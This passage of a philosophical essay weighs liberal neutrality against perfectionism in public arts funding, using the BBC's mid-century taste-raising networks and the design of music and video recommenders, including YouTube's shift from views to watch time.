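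Dworkin compares this structure to a shared language. As Hume explains the argument, the arts preserve and extend a stock of ideas and forms that people use to communicate and make sense of things. Everyone has an interest in this stock being rich, because it gives them deeper and more complex forms of life to choose from. People who never enter a theatre benefit too, since popular culture draws on high culture. Football fans, for example, benefited from opera when the BBC used Pavarotti's recording of "Nessun dorma" as the theme for its 1990 World Cup coverage.

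Nobody can be shut out of a richer culture once it exists, so people may leave others to pay for it, and too little of it may survive. Economists give the same reason for using taxes to pay for clean air and national defence. Dworkin also thinks justice requires people to leave future generations a cultural structure at least as rich as the one they inherited.

Quong objects that opera is not this kind of good, because an opera house can charge for admission. Hume replies that a policy can give some people private benefits and still produce a good that everyone shares. Subsidised trains mainly benefit passengers, but if enough drivers switch to them the whole city breathes cleaner air. The reply is sound, within limits. Someone without a ticket to *Tosca* can still hear film music by a composer who learned from Puccini.

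Still, Dworkin's argument supports opera in general much better than it supports this opera house. If forty other cities keep the repertoire alive and train the singers, the town's £2 million adds very little to the structure of the culture. The last puppet theatre in the country might have a better claim to the money. Noël Carroll similarly objects that many activities besides art contribute to how people interpret the world, and that the argument gives no reason to fund art in particular.

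The main difficulty is the word "rich". Dworkin wants a culture that "multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value", but to count distinct possibilities, someone has to decide which differences matter. Two styles of techno may sound identical to the councillor and very different to a teenager. If the councillor says that opera adds more to the culture than a third style of techno because it is deeper, he is ranking the contents after all. If he ignores depth, a thousand advertising jingles may count as a very rich culture. A music service that tries to offer variety without judging quality must also decide which songs count as different.

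Dworkin could answer that he ranks whole cultures, and that preferring more options to fewer is a much weaker judgement than preferring Titian to football. This is true, and it answers part of the charge, because a council could use his standard to support opera one year and hip-hop the next without claiming that either audience lives better. But a member of a strict religious community may think that people live best with a few well-understood ways of life, and that more options mostly bring confusion. Dworkin's policy taxes her on the assumption that she is wrong about the good life.

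In *Liberalism, Art, and Funding*, Murray suggests another defence, based on the difference between moral and aesthetic value. If the two are distinct, a council that judges one opera finer than another need not be judging anybody's way of life. This is plausible for someone who plays music while cooking, but less convincing for someone who has organised her life around an art that the council thinks second-rate.

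Dworkin later relaxed his position. In a lecture published in 1995, he wrote that nothing in its argument prevented a state that had met the demands of justice from supporting art that would not survive in the market, on the ground that art improves the value of the lives people can lead. That ground is openly a judgement about what makes lives better, though the state may act on it only after it has met the demands of justice, much as in Rawls's later work.

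### Must the reasons be visible?

Harry Brighouse objects to arts funding even if its defenders are sincere and their aim is neutral, because he thinks citizens must be able to see that the aim is neutral. The town's councillors may honestly want to protect a rich cultural structure, but if most of them hold opera season tickets, the football fan has good reason to wonder whether they are funding their own tastes.

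Murray sums up the requirement in the maxim that justice must be seen to be done. According to Hume, Brighouse distinguishes two versions of it. In the weaker version, reasonable people must be able to believe, on the available evidence, that a policy is just. The stronger version applies to policies that justice permits but does not require, and it says there should be little room for reasonable suspicion that the government's stated reasons are not its real ones. Brighouse thinks arts funding fails this stronger test because art is so often tied to a worldview. We speak of Christian, Muslim and Communist art, he says, but we don't speak of highways that way.

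Hume replies by comparing arts funding to road building. Residents near a new highway often suspect that politicians have protected their own neighbourhoods, and no official explanation will persuade all of them otherwise. Few people think the state should stop building roads for that reason. Suspicion also often gets people involved in politics, whereas Brighouse fears it will keep them out.

Hume is right that the stronger test would rule out too much. But the comparison with roads also helps Brighouse. A council can publish journey times before and after a road opens, and a suspicious resident can check them. There is no similar figure for the richness of a culture. Hume mentions voting and lotteries as ways to make arts decisions fairer. A lottery would stop councillors from favouring their friends among the applicants, but somebody would still have to decide who could apply.

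### Defending arts funding to people who dislike art

Other neutral defences replace richness with a benefit that is easier to identify, and the simplest is money. Hume grants that some of the Metropolitan Museum's public funding probably pays for itself in wider economic benefits to New Yorkers. If the opera house brought enough business to local hotels and restaurants, the football fan could gain more than the subsidy costs them. But this argument supports funding whatever draws crowds, which might be a bigger football stadium.

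Equality is another possible reason to fund opera, since subsidised tickets let poorer people hear it. Rushton (2023), in *New Rushton working paper on equality and public funding for the arts*, argues that equality is not a good reason to create an arts council, however strongly one cares about it, because there are more effective ways to reduce inequality. Brighouse similarly argues that money to spend as they chose would serve residents of poor city districts better than arts projects do. This is a strong objection to using opera to relieve poverty. It has less force against free music lessons in schools, because a child cannot use her parents' cash grant to discover whether she has a talent for singing.

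Ori Lev argues that the state should fund the arts because the market alone would not fully provide the conditions in which people can nurture certain capacities. Whether this argument is neutral depends on the capacities. Every citizen has an interest in being able to form and revise a conception of the good, which requires some acquaintance with different ways of living. People who think opera is a waste of time, however, can reasonably do without the capacity to appreciate it.

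Hume's own defence is the most detailed. He argues that arts funding can promote cultural literacy, which is citizens' ability to understand people whose lives and backgrounds differ from their own. A novel or film can help people understand another way of life by engaging their feelings and imagination, which a civics lesson rarely does. Hume values this understanding only because it helps people act as citizens and treat one another as equals, and he does not claim that art makes anyone's life better.

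He tests the argument on someone who seems to gain nothing from public arts funding. Sally lives contentedly in a religious community that regards homosexuality as a disorder, and she never visits galleries. A gay bookshop on her street baffles her. The local government then helps shops stock books by marginalised writers and puts photographs of gay people's lives in public buildings. Sally passes the photographs every day, and her neighbours, some of whom have read such books or seen such films, begin to talk differently. She finds the people around her less bewildering, even if her religious beliefs stay the same.

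Sally might reply that her confusion never troubled her, and that the council is trying to change her mind. Hume could answer that a neutral policy need not please adherents of every doctrine, and that citizens who share a government have an interest in understanding one another. That is a reasonable defence of the aim, but the method deserves more scrutiny than he gives it, because it works partly through repeated exposure that Sally did not seek. A feed may shift a person's tastes in the same way. The council's method is at least visible, since anyone can see what is in a shop window and ask who paid for it.

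Hume largely escapes the charge against Dworkin, because a council can ask whether a play helps people understand their neighbours without first deciding whether it is great art. But he also holds that a neutral justification is sincere only if the policy can be shown to serve its aim efficiently and effectively compared with the known alternatives. He argues that the arts are a distinctive and affordable way to serve this aim, but does not compare them in detail with language teaching, school exchanges or other policies, so his case is promising but unfinished by his own standard.

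A panel also has to judge quality when it chooses among applicants. Hume points out that officials use standards of merit in defence and public health as well. A health service that buys the better of two vaccines is not endorsing a way of life, and a panel may likewise choose the better-written of two novels because more readers will finish it and be moved by it. If the panel prefers a novel that fewer people will read or learn from, only because it is finer, cultural literacy no longer explains the choice. Hume accepts that the objection from neutrality then regains its force.

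His defence would also justify funding rather little opera. He says that works already familiar to a broad public have a weaker claim, and that Cubist painting would probably not qualify because early twentieth-century Paris has so little to do with democratic life today. A new opera about families who have recently moved to the town might well deserve a grant, but a tenth revival of *La traviata* for an audience that knows it by heart would not, nor would a forgotten baroque opera from which nobody would learn anything about their neighbours. Someone who wants the town to fund these has to argue that they are worth having because they are good. Quong would not let the council act on that reason, while the later Rawls would let a majority do so once basic justice is secure. Raz goes further and thinks helping people to lead good lives is part of a government's job.

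## A broadcaster that set out to raise taste: the case for perfectionism

For more than thirty years the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) tried to improve the nation's taste. John Reith, its first director-general, ran it until 1938 as a monopoly, paid for by a licence that every household with a radio had to buy. In 1924 he wrote that few people know what they want, and very few what they need. Bentham could have accepted the claim about wants, since people cannot want music they have never heard, but the claim about needs implies that somebody else knows better.

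Reith ran the BBC accordingly. Lewis reports in *A Claim to Be Heard* that a 1924 memorandum reserved the microphone for people with a claim to be heard above their fellows on a subject. According to Stoller (2015), in *Classical Music on UK Radio 1945-1995*, Reith thought the BBC should lead its listeners rather than follow them. The BBC did not begin daily surveys of what people listened to until 1939, after he had left.

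### Haley's pyramid

William Haley, director-general from 1944, turned Reith's attitude into a plan. He divided BBC radio into three networks: the Light Programme for entertainment, the Home Service for a mixed audience and, from September 1946, the Third Programme for serious music, drama and talks. The Church Times (2016) gives the planned shares of listeners as 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Haley expected these shares to change as people moved from lighter to more serious programmes.

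He later explained how this would work, using Richard Strauss's opera *Der Rosenkavalier* as an example. The Light Programme would play the waltz. A week or ten days later the Home Service would broadcast the most tuneful act, and within the month the Third Programme would perform the whole opera. He thought it would take many years to move listeners from one level to the next. In 1946 he told the BBC's governors that nobody could raise public taste by plunging an unsuspecting listener from a dance band into Bach.

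Others at the BBC saw the Third differently. Under its terms of reference, the Third was for an audience already familiar with the arts and did not need to cultivate any other. George Barnes, who ran it, promised "few 'hearing aids'" for listeners. A newcomer who worked up to the Third, as Haley intended, would therefore hear a complete opera with very little help in understanding it.

The Light Programme was better at helping newcomers. Its series *Music in Miniature*, which it billed as a musical entertainment, mixed Beethoven and Mozart with less familiar composers. Nearly three million people heard the edition broadcast in the week of May 1946 that Stoller sampled. An internal BBC report of 1949 praised the series for having "handed out good stuff without giving the game away" and for avoiding forbidding words such as "string quartet".

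### Did listeners move up?

The Third's audience was small and soon got smaller. At the end of 1946, the BBC claimed 2.35 million patrons, meaning people who ever tuned in. After the Third's first nine months, Time put its audience at about 900,000 a night. A 1952 survey found about 1.6 million listeners a week. The Church Times says the Third never came close to its planned ten per cent.

Television was taking listeners from all three networks, so a falling audience does not by itself show that nobody moved up. A better test is to compare the Third with the Light. The table gives Stoller's figures for the median classical programme on each network in one week of May.

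| Year | Light | Home | Third | Third listeners per 100 on the Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1,750,000 | 1,225,000 | 700,000 | 40 |
| 1949 | 720,000 | 540,000 | 108,000 | 15 |
| 1953 | 365,000 | 365,000 | 73,000 | 20 |
| 1957 | 378,000 | 378,000 | 38,000 | 10 |

If many listeners had moved from the Light to the Third, the last column should have risen, but it fell sharply. The Home Service caught up with the Light, which might mean that some Light listeners moved up to it, but it might equally mean that Light listeners were the first to buy televisions. The figures are rough, because each row covers a single week and the BBC rounded the larger audiences to whole percentages of the population. The Third also suffered from poor reception.

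In 1947, BBC researchers came closer to testing the plan directly. They found that the number of people who were really fond of the Third had not grown between October and June, although many had tried it for the first time during that period. This is evidence against a quick conversion, but Haley had in mind a much longer period than nine months. Nobody seems to have followed the same listeners for years, so a few may have moved up to the Third while others left it.

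The same research undermines the idea that only educated people could enjoy the Third. The Third appealed strongly to 30 per cent of the upper middle class and only 4 per cent of the working class, much as Bourdieu would have predicted. But the working class was so large that it supplied about a third of the enthusiasts. Stoller argues that the BBC never acted on this finding. By 1953 its researchers were describing some listeners who enjoyed the Third as unlikely to be able to meet it "on equal terms".

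The BBC gave up the plan in 1957, under pressure from commercial television. In a memorandum, Richard D'Arcy Marriott, an adviser to the head of radio, had rejected the mission to educate and uplift people and described about half the population as "very simple people" who looked to radio for relaxation. The BBC took classical music off the Light Programme and cut the Third's hours. According to *Pendulum and Pyramid* (Fairlie, 1957), T. S. Eliot led the defence of the Third, but neither he nor other critics of popular programming had any broad strategy for broadcasting.

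Stoller estimates that a million or more people lost the chance to come across classical music on a station they already listened to because of the change. They do not appear to have looked for it elsewhere, since the Home Service's audience for classical music did not grow in the week he sampled in 1958. So the Light Programme may have succeeded modestly by Bentham's standard, because it gave people pleasure, but failed by Haley's, because it did not give them a taste strong enough to make them change stations.

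*The Envy of the World*, in the London Review of Books, calls the pyramid "less élitist than idealist". That is a fair description of Haley, but less so of some of his colleagues. His plan had little chance of working, because the people running the top network did not much want the listeners he was sending up to it.

The ambition to change taste survived in a narrower form. William Glock took charge of the BBC's music in 1959. Leo Black, a BBC music producer, recalled Glock saying that he was broadcasting music listeners would come to like a year later. Listeners could later prove this forecast wrong. Black added that some of the enthusiasts behind the new-music series *Music in Our Time* probably did not expect the public ever to like the music. They must have thought it worth broadcasting anyway.

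### "What the public wants"

In 1962 a government committee under the industrialist Harry Pilkington gave the best-known official defence of leading the audience. It found much of commercial television trivial and attacked the companies' claim that they were giving the public what it wanted. The committee argued that this claim sounded democratic but was patronising and arrogant, because the companies were treating the public as one mass audience and taking that audience's average past experience as the limit of what anybody could want.

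The committee was right that ratings measure choices among the programmes on offer. They cannot show how many people would watch a good play that nobody has broadcast. But this is an argument for offering a wide range of programmes, and a neutral broadcaster could accept it. It does not show that viewers who have seen both a good play and a quiz show ought to prefer the play.

Marriott's memorandum illustrates the committee's charge of arrogance. He wanted to stop trying to improve people partly because he thought so little of them. A broadcaster can therefore insult its audience by catering to its tastes as well as by trying to change them. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason to widen people's choices that does not depend on a low opinion of those people.

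### Raz on autonomy

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that governments should help people live autonomously, as part authors of their own lives. He says this requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

The first is the mental ability to form plans and carry them out. The second is an adequate range of options. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat, sleep or scratch himself. He also imagines a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so that every choice she makes is about staying alive. Their options are too limited for either of them to direct much of their life.

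The third condition is independence, which both coercion and manipulation can destroy. Coercion reduces a person's options, while manipulation can leave them all in place but distort how she reaches decisions or forms preferences.

Raz then argues that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A man who decides to cheat pensioners is, if anything, worse for having decided freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that concern for autonomy therefore gives a government no reason to protect worthless options. The example does not quite prove this, because the harm to the pensioners might explain why free cheating is worse. Someone who freely wastes her own evening on a worthless programme harms nobody else, and many people would say it still matters that she chose it.

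Next, Raz claims that valuable options depend on social forms, by which he means shared practices and the beliefs and institutions that support them. Nobody can be a barrister without courts. Even looking at birds makes someone a bird-watcher only where people recognise something like it as a pastime. Similarly, a child cannot aspire to play in a string quartet if nobody around her writes, teaches or listens to chamber music. She cannot create that option by herself, so Raz thinks the government has a duty to help keep such practices alive. He warns that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of our culture.

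Raz's perfectionism rules out most coercion. Mill's harm principle allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Raz derives his own version from autonomy and extends it to harm that people do to themselves. A government that imprisoned people for listening to bad music would violate their independence and treat them with contempt. It would also deprive them of far more than bad music, including their jobs, their friends and good music. Subsidies, prizes and free lessons do none of this. Raz can allow the taxes that fund them because he counts depriving people of worthwhile opportunities as a harm.

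Raz's argument supports only part of what the BBC did. It gives a good reason for having a Third Programme, which helped to keep a practice alive by broadcasting music that few other institutions would have paid for. It gives less support to the pyramid, because Raz believes that there are many good ways to live and that nobody can rank them against each other. A devoted dance-band fan may already have one of them. A Razian broadcaster could introduce her to opera to give her more choice, but it would have no reason to count her as a failure if she went back to the band.

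### Quong's objections

Jonathan Quong, who wants neutrality to govern every political decision, argues in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) that even gentle perfectionism is manipulative and paternalistic.

Suppose a concert costs £20 a seat to put on. The state taxes a football fan £15 and then offers her a ticket for £5. She goes because she can no longer afford the match and the concert is cheap. Quong objects that this is manipulation, because the state got her there by first taking money she would have spent on something else, and so subjected her choice to its will.

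She does have a complaint about the tax. But if she knows about both the tax and the subsidy, nothing has distorted her reasoning, so it is odd to call the policy manipulation in Raz's sense. She can compare the concert with her other options, go or stay at home, and vote against the policy next year.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Suppose everyone has a fair income and knows what concerts are like. If they still will not pay £20 for a seat, a government that subsidises the tickets for their own good must think they misjudge the concert's value to them. Quong says this denies their equal moral status, because it treats them as less than fully able to form and pursue a conception of the good.

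The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that a government might fund great music for the sake of the art rather than the audience. Some producers of *Music in Our Time* could have used this defence, but Haley could not, because he wanted to improve his listeners.

Perfectionists also reply that a person can make mistakes without being anyone's inferior. Governments enforce laws about justice that some citizens sincerely reject, and we do not usually think this denies those citizens' equal status. That seems right, but laws about justice protect other people, and Haley's listener who never gets past the waltz wrongs nobody. Quong can still ask why the state should concern itself with her mistake.

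### Can perfectionism be moderate?

Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, answers that the state can promote good lives without imposing a controversial philosophy. It can rely on judgements such as "art contributes to the good life of most, if not all, people". These judgements allow for exceptions, such as a hermit for whom friendship has no value. Gerald Gaus would object that a policy needs a conclusive reason for every reasonable citizen, and that people who share the same values rank them differently. Mang replies that the state can promote friendship because it matters to far more people than solitude does, without ranking it above solitude.

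Mang compares the hermit to a student whose college fees pay for job-interview workshops she will never attend. She has little reason to complain if the same fees also pay for scholarships she can use. Similarly, the hermit may gain from public support for art or knowledge. Mang admits that taxation is coercive, but distinguishes taxing a man to fund museums from forcing him to take a three-year art course. He thinks the tax is justifiable if the whole package benefits everyone reasonably fairly and each part of it is clearly important to public welfare.

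This is a good defence of having some arts budget, but it gives a broadcaster little guidance on what to play. Almost everyone can agree that art enriches most lives because the claim leaves open which art. It supports the Light Programme as well as the Third. To justify moving people from one to the other, Haley needed a claim about the relative worth of opera and dance music, which people disagree about.

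Mang's *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* adds that citizens should use piecemeal, widely accepted judgements out of civility, since they will never agree on a complete moral doctrine. It also reports an objection from Tahzib, who accepts the general approach but says that moderate perfectionists have not shown that no reasonable person could reject their judgements. To solve this, Tahzib builds some commitment to human excellence into the definition of the citizens to whom the state owes a justification, much as Rawls builds in a commitment to freedom and equality. That makes agreement easier, but a football fan who doesn't share the commitment may feel that the definition excludes her.

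Tahzib also answers Matthew Kramer, who compares a state that tries to edify its citizens to a village busybody handing out homemade fudge to encourage propriety. Tahzib thinks the state has a duty to promote people's flourishing, and he is right that the comparison begs the question by assuming that their flourishing is none of the state's business. But someone who doubts this duty can fairly ask for an argument for it before she accepts the state's attempts to edify her.

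### When the listener cannot see the means

All these replies concern policies like a museum grant, which anyone can look up. Now suppose a public broadcaster's managers want to improve people's taste, so they give string quartets extra weight in its app's recommendations without telling anyone.

Two of the replies still hold. The managers may be right that listeners sometimes misjudge what is good for them, and wanting to keep chamber music alive is not paternalism. Mang's answer on coercion is also as strong as before, since the extra weight doesn't raise what listeners pay and they can skip the quartet.

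The reply to the charge of manipulation fails for the app. The concert-goer knew of the subsidy, so she could reason about it. The app's user probably thinks the quartet is at the top because it suits her, and this false belief may affect how long she listens. If the app tries many sequences until one changes her taste, it comes close to Raz's description of manipulation. Raz's theory therefore gives perfectionists a reason to object to the hidden weight, even if quartets are as good as the managers think.

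Perfectionists also lose an important answer to the charge of disrespect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the state respects citizens as rational people when it supports a good way of life and gives them its real reasons. Citizens can then argue back. Managers who keep the weight secret give people no reasons to argue with, and so avoid the discussion that would have shown respect.

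Mang's argument about the whole package is harder to check when applied to an app. Anyone can read a national arts budget and see whether it includes something for the hermit, but an app gives each user a different package, and she sees only her own. An app can, however, make exceptions that a government cannot. Quong observes that states usually cannot make fine distinctions between citizens, so a policy that is good for most people also applies to those it does not suit. A recommender could stop offering quartets to someone who has given them a fair chance and dislikes them.

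*Music in Miniature* was an intermediate case. Its producers concealed their educational purpose and avoided words that would have put people off. But everybody heard the same programme, the *Radio Times* published the schedule, and a critic could complain about it in the newspaper. A broadcaster that wanted to do the same through an app could publish the weights, label the recommendation as an attempt to broaden the user's taste, and let her turn it off. Some people would turn it off, and a perfectionist who takes autonomy seriously has to accept that.

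### Recommenders for public broadcasters

The anthropologist Georgina Born has studied the BBC for more than two decades. She and her colleagues, including the computer scientist Fernando Diaz, have argued that music recommenders on both commercial and public services should draw on principles of public broadcasting such as universality, diversity, quality, innovation and accountability.

Their main complaints about existing systems are that personalisation treats listeners as separate individuals, neglecting the public that forms when many people know the same songs, and that designers assume a user arrives with a finished taste and wants more of the same. Born and her colleagues think that people's taste develops through what they hear, so whoever selects the music has some responsibility for how that taste develops. They borrow from the literary theorist Hans Robert Jauss the idea that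 an audience comes to a work with a "horizon of expectations". A good new song gives fans of its genre some of what they expect and also goes beyond it, which changes what they expect next time.

This is a perfectionist view, since it holds that taste can progress and that institutions should help it to. Haley's version assumes one highest form of taste, whereas Born and her colleagues judge quality within each genre and insist that their argument applies to popular music as much as to art music. For example, the BBC's pop station, Radio 1, adopted the policy "New Music First" in the late 1990s and used its independence from advertisers to play unfamiliar bands. A fan of dance music could benefit from this without being led to opera. But somebody still has to decide how many places in a list go to each genre, and standards that apply only within a genre cannot settle that.

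The group would give such judgements to human editors, who would answer to communities of people who know and care about the music. This improves on Mill's judges in one respect, because the editors must explain themselves to others who know the genre. But the arrangement may also favour whatever existing fans admire. People who have never felt welcome in a classical audience would have little say in what the classical editors choose.

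Diaz, Born and colleagues have also proposed a measure called commonality, which estimates how far a system makes a whole population familiar with a category that editors have selected. Each user is more likely to become familiar with the category if the system places more of it near the top of her list. Multiplying the users' individual probabilities together gives the probability that every user becomes familiar with it.

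Suppose that editors in Wales choose songs in Welsh as the category, and that there are three listeners. The figures are invented.

| System | First listener | Second listener | Third listener | Average | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Shared | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The personalised system does slightly better on average because it plays many Welsh songs to the two people who already like them. The shared system scores nearly three times as high on commonality because everyone hears some. Ordinary diversity measures would not capture this difference, since three varied lists with nothing in common can score highly on them.

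Multiplication makes the measure very sensitive to people who are left out. If one listener never gets a Welsh song, commonality is zero, however likely everyone else is to get one. With a thousand listeners who each have a 99 per cent chance, commonality is still only about one in 23,000. So the number is useful for comparing two systems with the same users, but means little by itself. An engineer who maximised only commonality would have a strong incentive to keep pressing Welsh songs on the one listener who always skips them.

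A broadcaster could pursue commonality for a neutral reason. If songs in Welsh help citizens to understand their neighbours, the case for arts funding in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (2024) would apply to them too, and nobody would have to claim that the songs are better than others. The measure cannot show whether the songs do help, because it infers familiarity from what the system presents to people. The BBC broadcast Beethoven to millions on the Light Programme but could not tell how many of them had come to want more of his music.

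Born and her colleagues also acknowledge that listeners who receive the same song in separate personal playlists do not know they are sharing it. People who listened to the radio in 1946 knew that others were hearing the same concert. To create a public, an app would have to show listeners which songs it was playing to everyone. If it also gave the editors' reasons for choosing them, listeners could judge those reasons, which would answer much of the objection about manipulation.

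## Feeds that maximise watching time: what engagement assumes about a good life

A company that only wants people to keep watching can set aside the BBC's ambitions and let viewers decide whether opera is better than dance music. It can count what they do and show them more of the same. YouTube has changed what it counts more than once and has publicly explained why.

### Clicks, minutes and stars

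YouTube used to suggest videos that attracted a lot of views, and a view took little more than a click. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender at YouTube, imagines a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, then tries another and gets the same thing. Both videos disappoint her, but a system that counts views records both as successes.

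In March 2012 YouTube began ranking suggested videos by how long people spent watching. According to BusinessWorld, views fell by almost 20 per cent in a day, and most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported in October that search, which had relied mainly on hits and likes, was also taking watch time into account.

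In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube told video-makers that it wanted longer viewing sessions, so it would also credit a video for what people watched after it. Shortening a video so that more people finished it would not help, and padding it might backfire. YouTube said that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier", and that more viewing also gave its partners more chances to earn money.

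Goodrow told WNYC Studios that shoppers expect a camera salesman to say which model most people buy, but that it would be better if customers reported how much they liked the camera afterwards. He thought watch time did something like this for videos. That comparison is too generous, because watch time is more like a record of how many hours each customer spent with the camera, which could mean that they loved it or that they had trouble using it.

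By 2019 YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time". Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. It also reported that YouTube used such measures to decide staff pay, so a poor measure could distort the engineers' decisions as well as the software's output.

Goodrow concedes that "not all watchtime is equal". He has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since few people rate everything they watch, a model predicts the missing ratings. YouTube tests the model on real ratings held out of its training data.

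Suppose YouTube shows each of four videos a thousand times. The figures are invented.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Viewers giving 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Late-night clips | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 30% | 360 |
| Spanish lesson | 60 | 10 | 600 | 80% | 480 |
| How to fix a tap | 50 | 3 | 150 | 90% | 135 |

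The video with the misleading thumbnail gets the most clicks, the late-night clips the most minutes, and the Spanish lesson the most valued minutes. YouTube combines these signals with others, such as likes and shares, so no single column would determine the ranking. But the video about the tap does badly on all three measures, although nearly everyone who watches it is satisfied. It scores low even on valued watchtime because it solves the viewer's problem in three minutes, and if she then leaves to fix her tap, the session ends too.

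### Why engagement can look neutral

Revealed preferences are the wants that economists infer from a person's choices. Ranking by engagement serves these preferences, and its defenders can say that it judges nobody's taste. Unlike YouTube, a viewer knows what would make a good evening for her. She can also leave whenever she likes, so her staying is some evidence that she wants to. It may be better evidence than a survey answer, because people can say they like documentaries without having to watch any.

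Engagement ranking applies the same formula to a chess lecture and a prank. If chess holds people's attention, the feed ranks it higher, and nobody at the company has to decide whether chess is worthier than pranks. It also partly answers the Pilkington committee's complaint that ratings only measure choices among the programmes on offer, because a viewer who wants an obscure quartet can probably find it among YouTube's billions of videos.

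Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote a book on algorithmic harm, defends personalisation. In September 2026 he told the *Harvard Gazette*, in "Lately, my algorithm is trash", that he likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one tells him about a new book on constitutional law. He does not want to see anything about hockey, Jell-O, Beethoven or Bach, though he knows that many people do. A perfectionist who put Bach in his feed for his own good would have to explain why Sunstein, who already knows about Bach, is wrong not to want it there.

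Sunstein draws the line at manipulation, which he defines as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. A manipulator might exploit someone's lack of information, or biases such as limited attention and a focus on the short term. By this standard, a recommendation that Sunstein is grateful for on reflection is acceptable, but a feed that exploits his limited attention to keep him up until two in the morning is not. The distinction matters for the defence of engagement because both may add to his watch time.

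### The charge against engagement

Critics reply that engagement is itself a covert conception of the good. The company, like anyone who designs a recommender, has to choose what to measure, such as clicks, minutes watched or star ratings.

Once a company chooses to maximise watch time, videos that hold attention do better than videos that people use and leave. A feed can hold people's attention without giving them what they want. Emily Weinstein, who studies young people's use of technology at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette about a 17-year-old who got posts about school proms every time she refreshed her feed. The girl did not think the posts had changed how she felt about prom, but she wanted to see something else.

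Finally, the system treats time spent as a benefit. Two people may both live well, one by watching films all evening and the other by looking up a repair and going back to her workshop. A feed designed to maximise watching time can get much more of it from the first person.

Strictly speaking, only a person can have a conception of the good, and presumably nobody at YouTube thinks that watching YouTube is what makes life worth living. In its 2012 post, the company treats watching time as evidence of happiness, which is a factual claim that people with very different ideals could accept. But software that maximises minutes has no separate measure of happiness to test that claim against, so it ranks videos just as it would if minutes were what mattered in life. The charge therefore fairly describes how the system works, though not what its designers believe.

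### Serving a goal impartially

*Algorithmic neutrality*, by the philosopher Phillips-Brown (2024), helps to show that much of the disagreement comes from using "neutral" for two things. The paper defines a system's neutrality relative to its aim. An agency legally required to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives is not neutral if it withholds them from provinces that the opposition governs, because a value outside its aim has affected the distribution. Similarly, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if no other value affects its rankings. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above more relevant rivals.

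Pursuing a goal impartially does not make the goal neutral among ways of life. A feed that ranked every video by predicted watch time, without favouring the company's own productions, would pursue its goal impartially, and video-makers have good reason to care about that. Similarly, an examiner who marks Latin papers without seeing the names is impartial between the candidates, but the exam still favours people who know Latin.

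Phillips-Brown treats whether an aim is worth pursuing as a separate question. In December 2016, Google's top result for a search asking whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. The page was relevant to the question, so ranking it highly was correct for a search engine that aimed only at relevance. The aim was wrong, and a better search engine would aim at truth as well.

Goodrow makes a similar concession about satisfaction. He says that videos claiming the Earth is flat may delight some viewers, but that YouTube does not want to recommend them. Here YouTube puts truth ahead of the viewer's satisfaction, and a liberal who wants neutrality can accept this because the shape of the Earth is not a question about how to live.

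YouTube's decision in 2015 to demote "sensationalistic tabloid content" comes closer to judging taste. But Goodrow reports that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months compared with watch time without the limits, so a company interested only in watch time would have had reason to do the same. If YouTube's figure is right, the earlier ranking did not maximise watch time. Tabloid videos may have added a few minutes of watching at the time but reduced later watching by more.

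Phillips-Brown also argues that most systems cannot be neutral even relative to their own aims. One page about hurricanes may explain how they form, while another covers the famous Hurricane Katrina. Each is more relevant in one respect, and the aim of relevance does not settle how to weigh the two. Even with a single scale, minutes watched, YouTube had to choose whether to count time spent on one video, in one session or over a whole year. For valued watchtime it also had to choose a minimum rating, which it set at four stars.

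Some outside value has to settle such choices, so it is a weak criticism to say only that one did. A critic needs to say which value it was and why another would have been better. For example, a critic might argue that the company chose on the basis of revenue, and that viewers would have been better off if it had considered their long-term interests.

### Does "covert" require intention?

Phillips-Brown distinguishes the aim a system's operator states from the aim the operator intends. He imagines a search engine whose owners promise relevant results while secretly serving a political party. Their aim is covert in the ordinary sense. YouTube's adoption of watch time was not, because the company announced it and gave its reasons in a blog post for video-makers. Most viewers have probably never read that post, but this does not mean the company deceived them.

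A value can also affect a decision without anyone intending it. In another of Phillips-Brown's examples, a teacher tries to grade students on class participation but subconsciously gives higher marks to those whose parents donate to the university. If "covert" means only that the people affected cannot easily see which value is influencing a decision, then a value in a ranking system can be covert even if no one intended it.

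Intention matters more for blame. A company that honestly overestimates how well minutes watched track happiness does not violate neutrality of justification. Waldron's complaint that deliberately steering people insults them also has less force if nobody meant to steer them. But a company can rely on this excuse only until it learns that its estimate was wrong. Once Goodrow and his colleagues knew that people regretted some of their viewing, continuing to maximise minutes alone would have meant choosing to accept that regret.

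Sunstein's test does not clearly depend on intention either. He worries about algorithms that exploit people's biases, and a system can learn to do this by trial and error even if no engineer planned it.

### When more viewing means less benefit

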